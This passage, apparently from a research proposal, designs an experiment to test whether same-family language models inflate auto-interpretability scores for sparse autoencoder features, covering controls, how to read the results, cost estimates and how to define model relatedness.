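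The test texts should include some that distinguish between possible readings of the feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a method for finding them. It first identifies the feature's closest rivals by Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. The scorer then uses the description to compare a text for the feature with a text for a rival, and the score is the share of pairs in which it rates the feature's text higher. The method uses real activations to find the texts, so neither model family has to generate them.

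Researchers could also look for texts on which the two scorers make different predictions from the same description. Choosing texts this way will exaggerate the disagreement, so they should report the result alongside the score on ordinary text.

Finally, planted features, such as the neuron puzzles that Lee and colleagues used, let researchers check whether a description is correct. If related scorers still do better when the description is correct, they are not benefiting from a shared mistake about the feature. They may be better at understanding what the explainer wrote, which is harmless if the same two models will always work together.

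### How to read the results

| Outcome | Likely reading | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage, including on texts that separate readings | The choice of family has little effect on scores | Blind spots common to all families |
| Advantage vanishes after an outside paraphrase | The original descriptions contain private wording | Whether the paraphrase also changed the meaning |
| Advantage survives the paraphrase | The related models share an interpretation that does not depend on exact words | Whether unequal ability or a related paraphraser explains it |
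| Advantage persists on planted features with correct descriptions | Related models may communicate better | Whether people understand the descriptions equally well |
| Advantage appears only on texts that separate readings | Ordinary tests are too easy to reveal the difference | How often such texts occur in normal use |
| Advantage also appears with shuffled explanations | Something other than the description's meaning affects the scores | Whether its style or length is responsible |
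| All models do much better than people with model-written descriptions, but not with human-written ones | Language models share a way of reading that people do not | Whether the human readers lacked relevant knowledge |

More than one reading can be correct. For example, a paraphrase might reduce the advantage from 0.04 to 0.02, which would suggest that private wording explains about half of it. The 196-feature experiment would have too little power to establish this. It would also need to test the change in the advantage directly, since even a very small change could turn a significant advantage into a non-significant one.

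### What it would cost

The basic experiment is practical to run. For 196 features, two explainers and five draws, the explainers write 1,960 descriptions, one per call. If both scorers test each description by simulation, detection and fuzzing, with one call per test, they make another 11,760 calls, for a total of 13,720. The Pythia experiments in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* took 23,665 calls and about 24 hours. At that rate, the crossed experiment would take about 14 hours, or 55 hours for 784 features.

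If each simulation call covered only one of a feature's ten texts, the total for 196 features would rise from 13,720 calls to 49,000. Testing three paraphrases of each description in just one of the five draws would add about 7,400 calls, if each test again took one call.

Human readers are the expensive part of the experiment. If people read both explainers' descriptions of 50 features, with 20 passages for each description, they make 2,000 judgements. Different people should read the two descriptions of a feature, because reading the first would affect how they understood the second. With a standard deviation of 0.20, 50 features are enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 with 80% power. A small human study could therefore find serious inflation but would probably miss the smaller effects that the language-model experiment can detect.

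### Which models count as a family

Grouping models by developer is a reasonable start, but it fails when one company trains its model on the output of another company's model. In this form of distillation, the model learns to reproduce some of the other model's behaviour, so models from different developers could share the same habits of phrasing.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides some evidence that this kind of relationship matters. It measures how much a judge favours student models trained on text from a generator related to the judge. The average leakage score was 23.6% when the judge and generator were the same model, 19.3% when the generator had inherited from the judge through training on the same instructions, 8.9% when the two came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in one family. Inheritance therefore mattered much more than a shared family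 name.

These scores measure a judge's preferences, not its ability to predict feature activity, but a similar pattern in explanation would make a simple comparison of matched and mismatched pairs misleading. If B learned from A and mismatched pairs therefore kept four-fifths of the same-family bonus, a true advantage of 0.04 would appear as 0.008, and the researchers would probably conclude that family had no effect.

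A better design would record how closely each pair of models is related before the experiment begins, and estimate a separate bonus for each degree of relatedness. The degrees could include the same model, a model trained on the other's output, the same series, the same developer, and no known connection. The experiment would need at least two models per developer. With only one, every matched pair would use the same model as both explainer and simulator, so the experiment could not separate a family effect from the effect of using the same model twice.

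Developers often do not disclose enough about training to classify every pair of models as related or unrelated. Researchers could instead measure how similar two models are, for example by how often they make the same errors or how predictable the explainer's descriptions are to the scorer. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that predictability is worth recording, although measuring it requires access to token probabilities. If the interaction increased with predictability even between models from different developers, grouping those models as unrelated would have hidden part of the effect.
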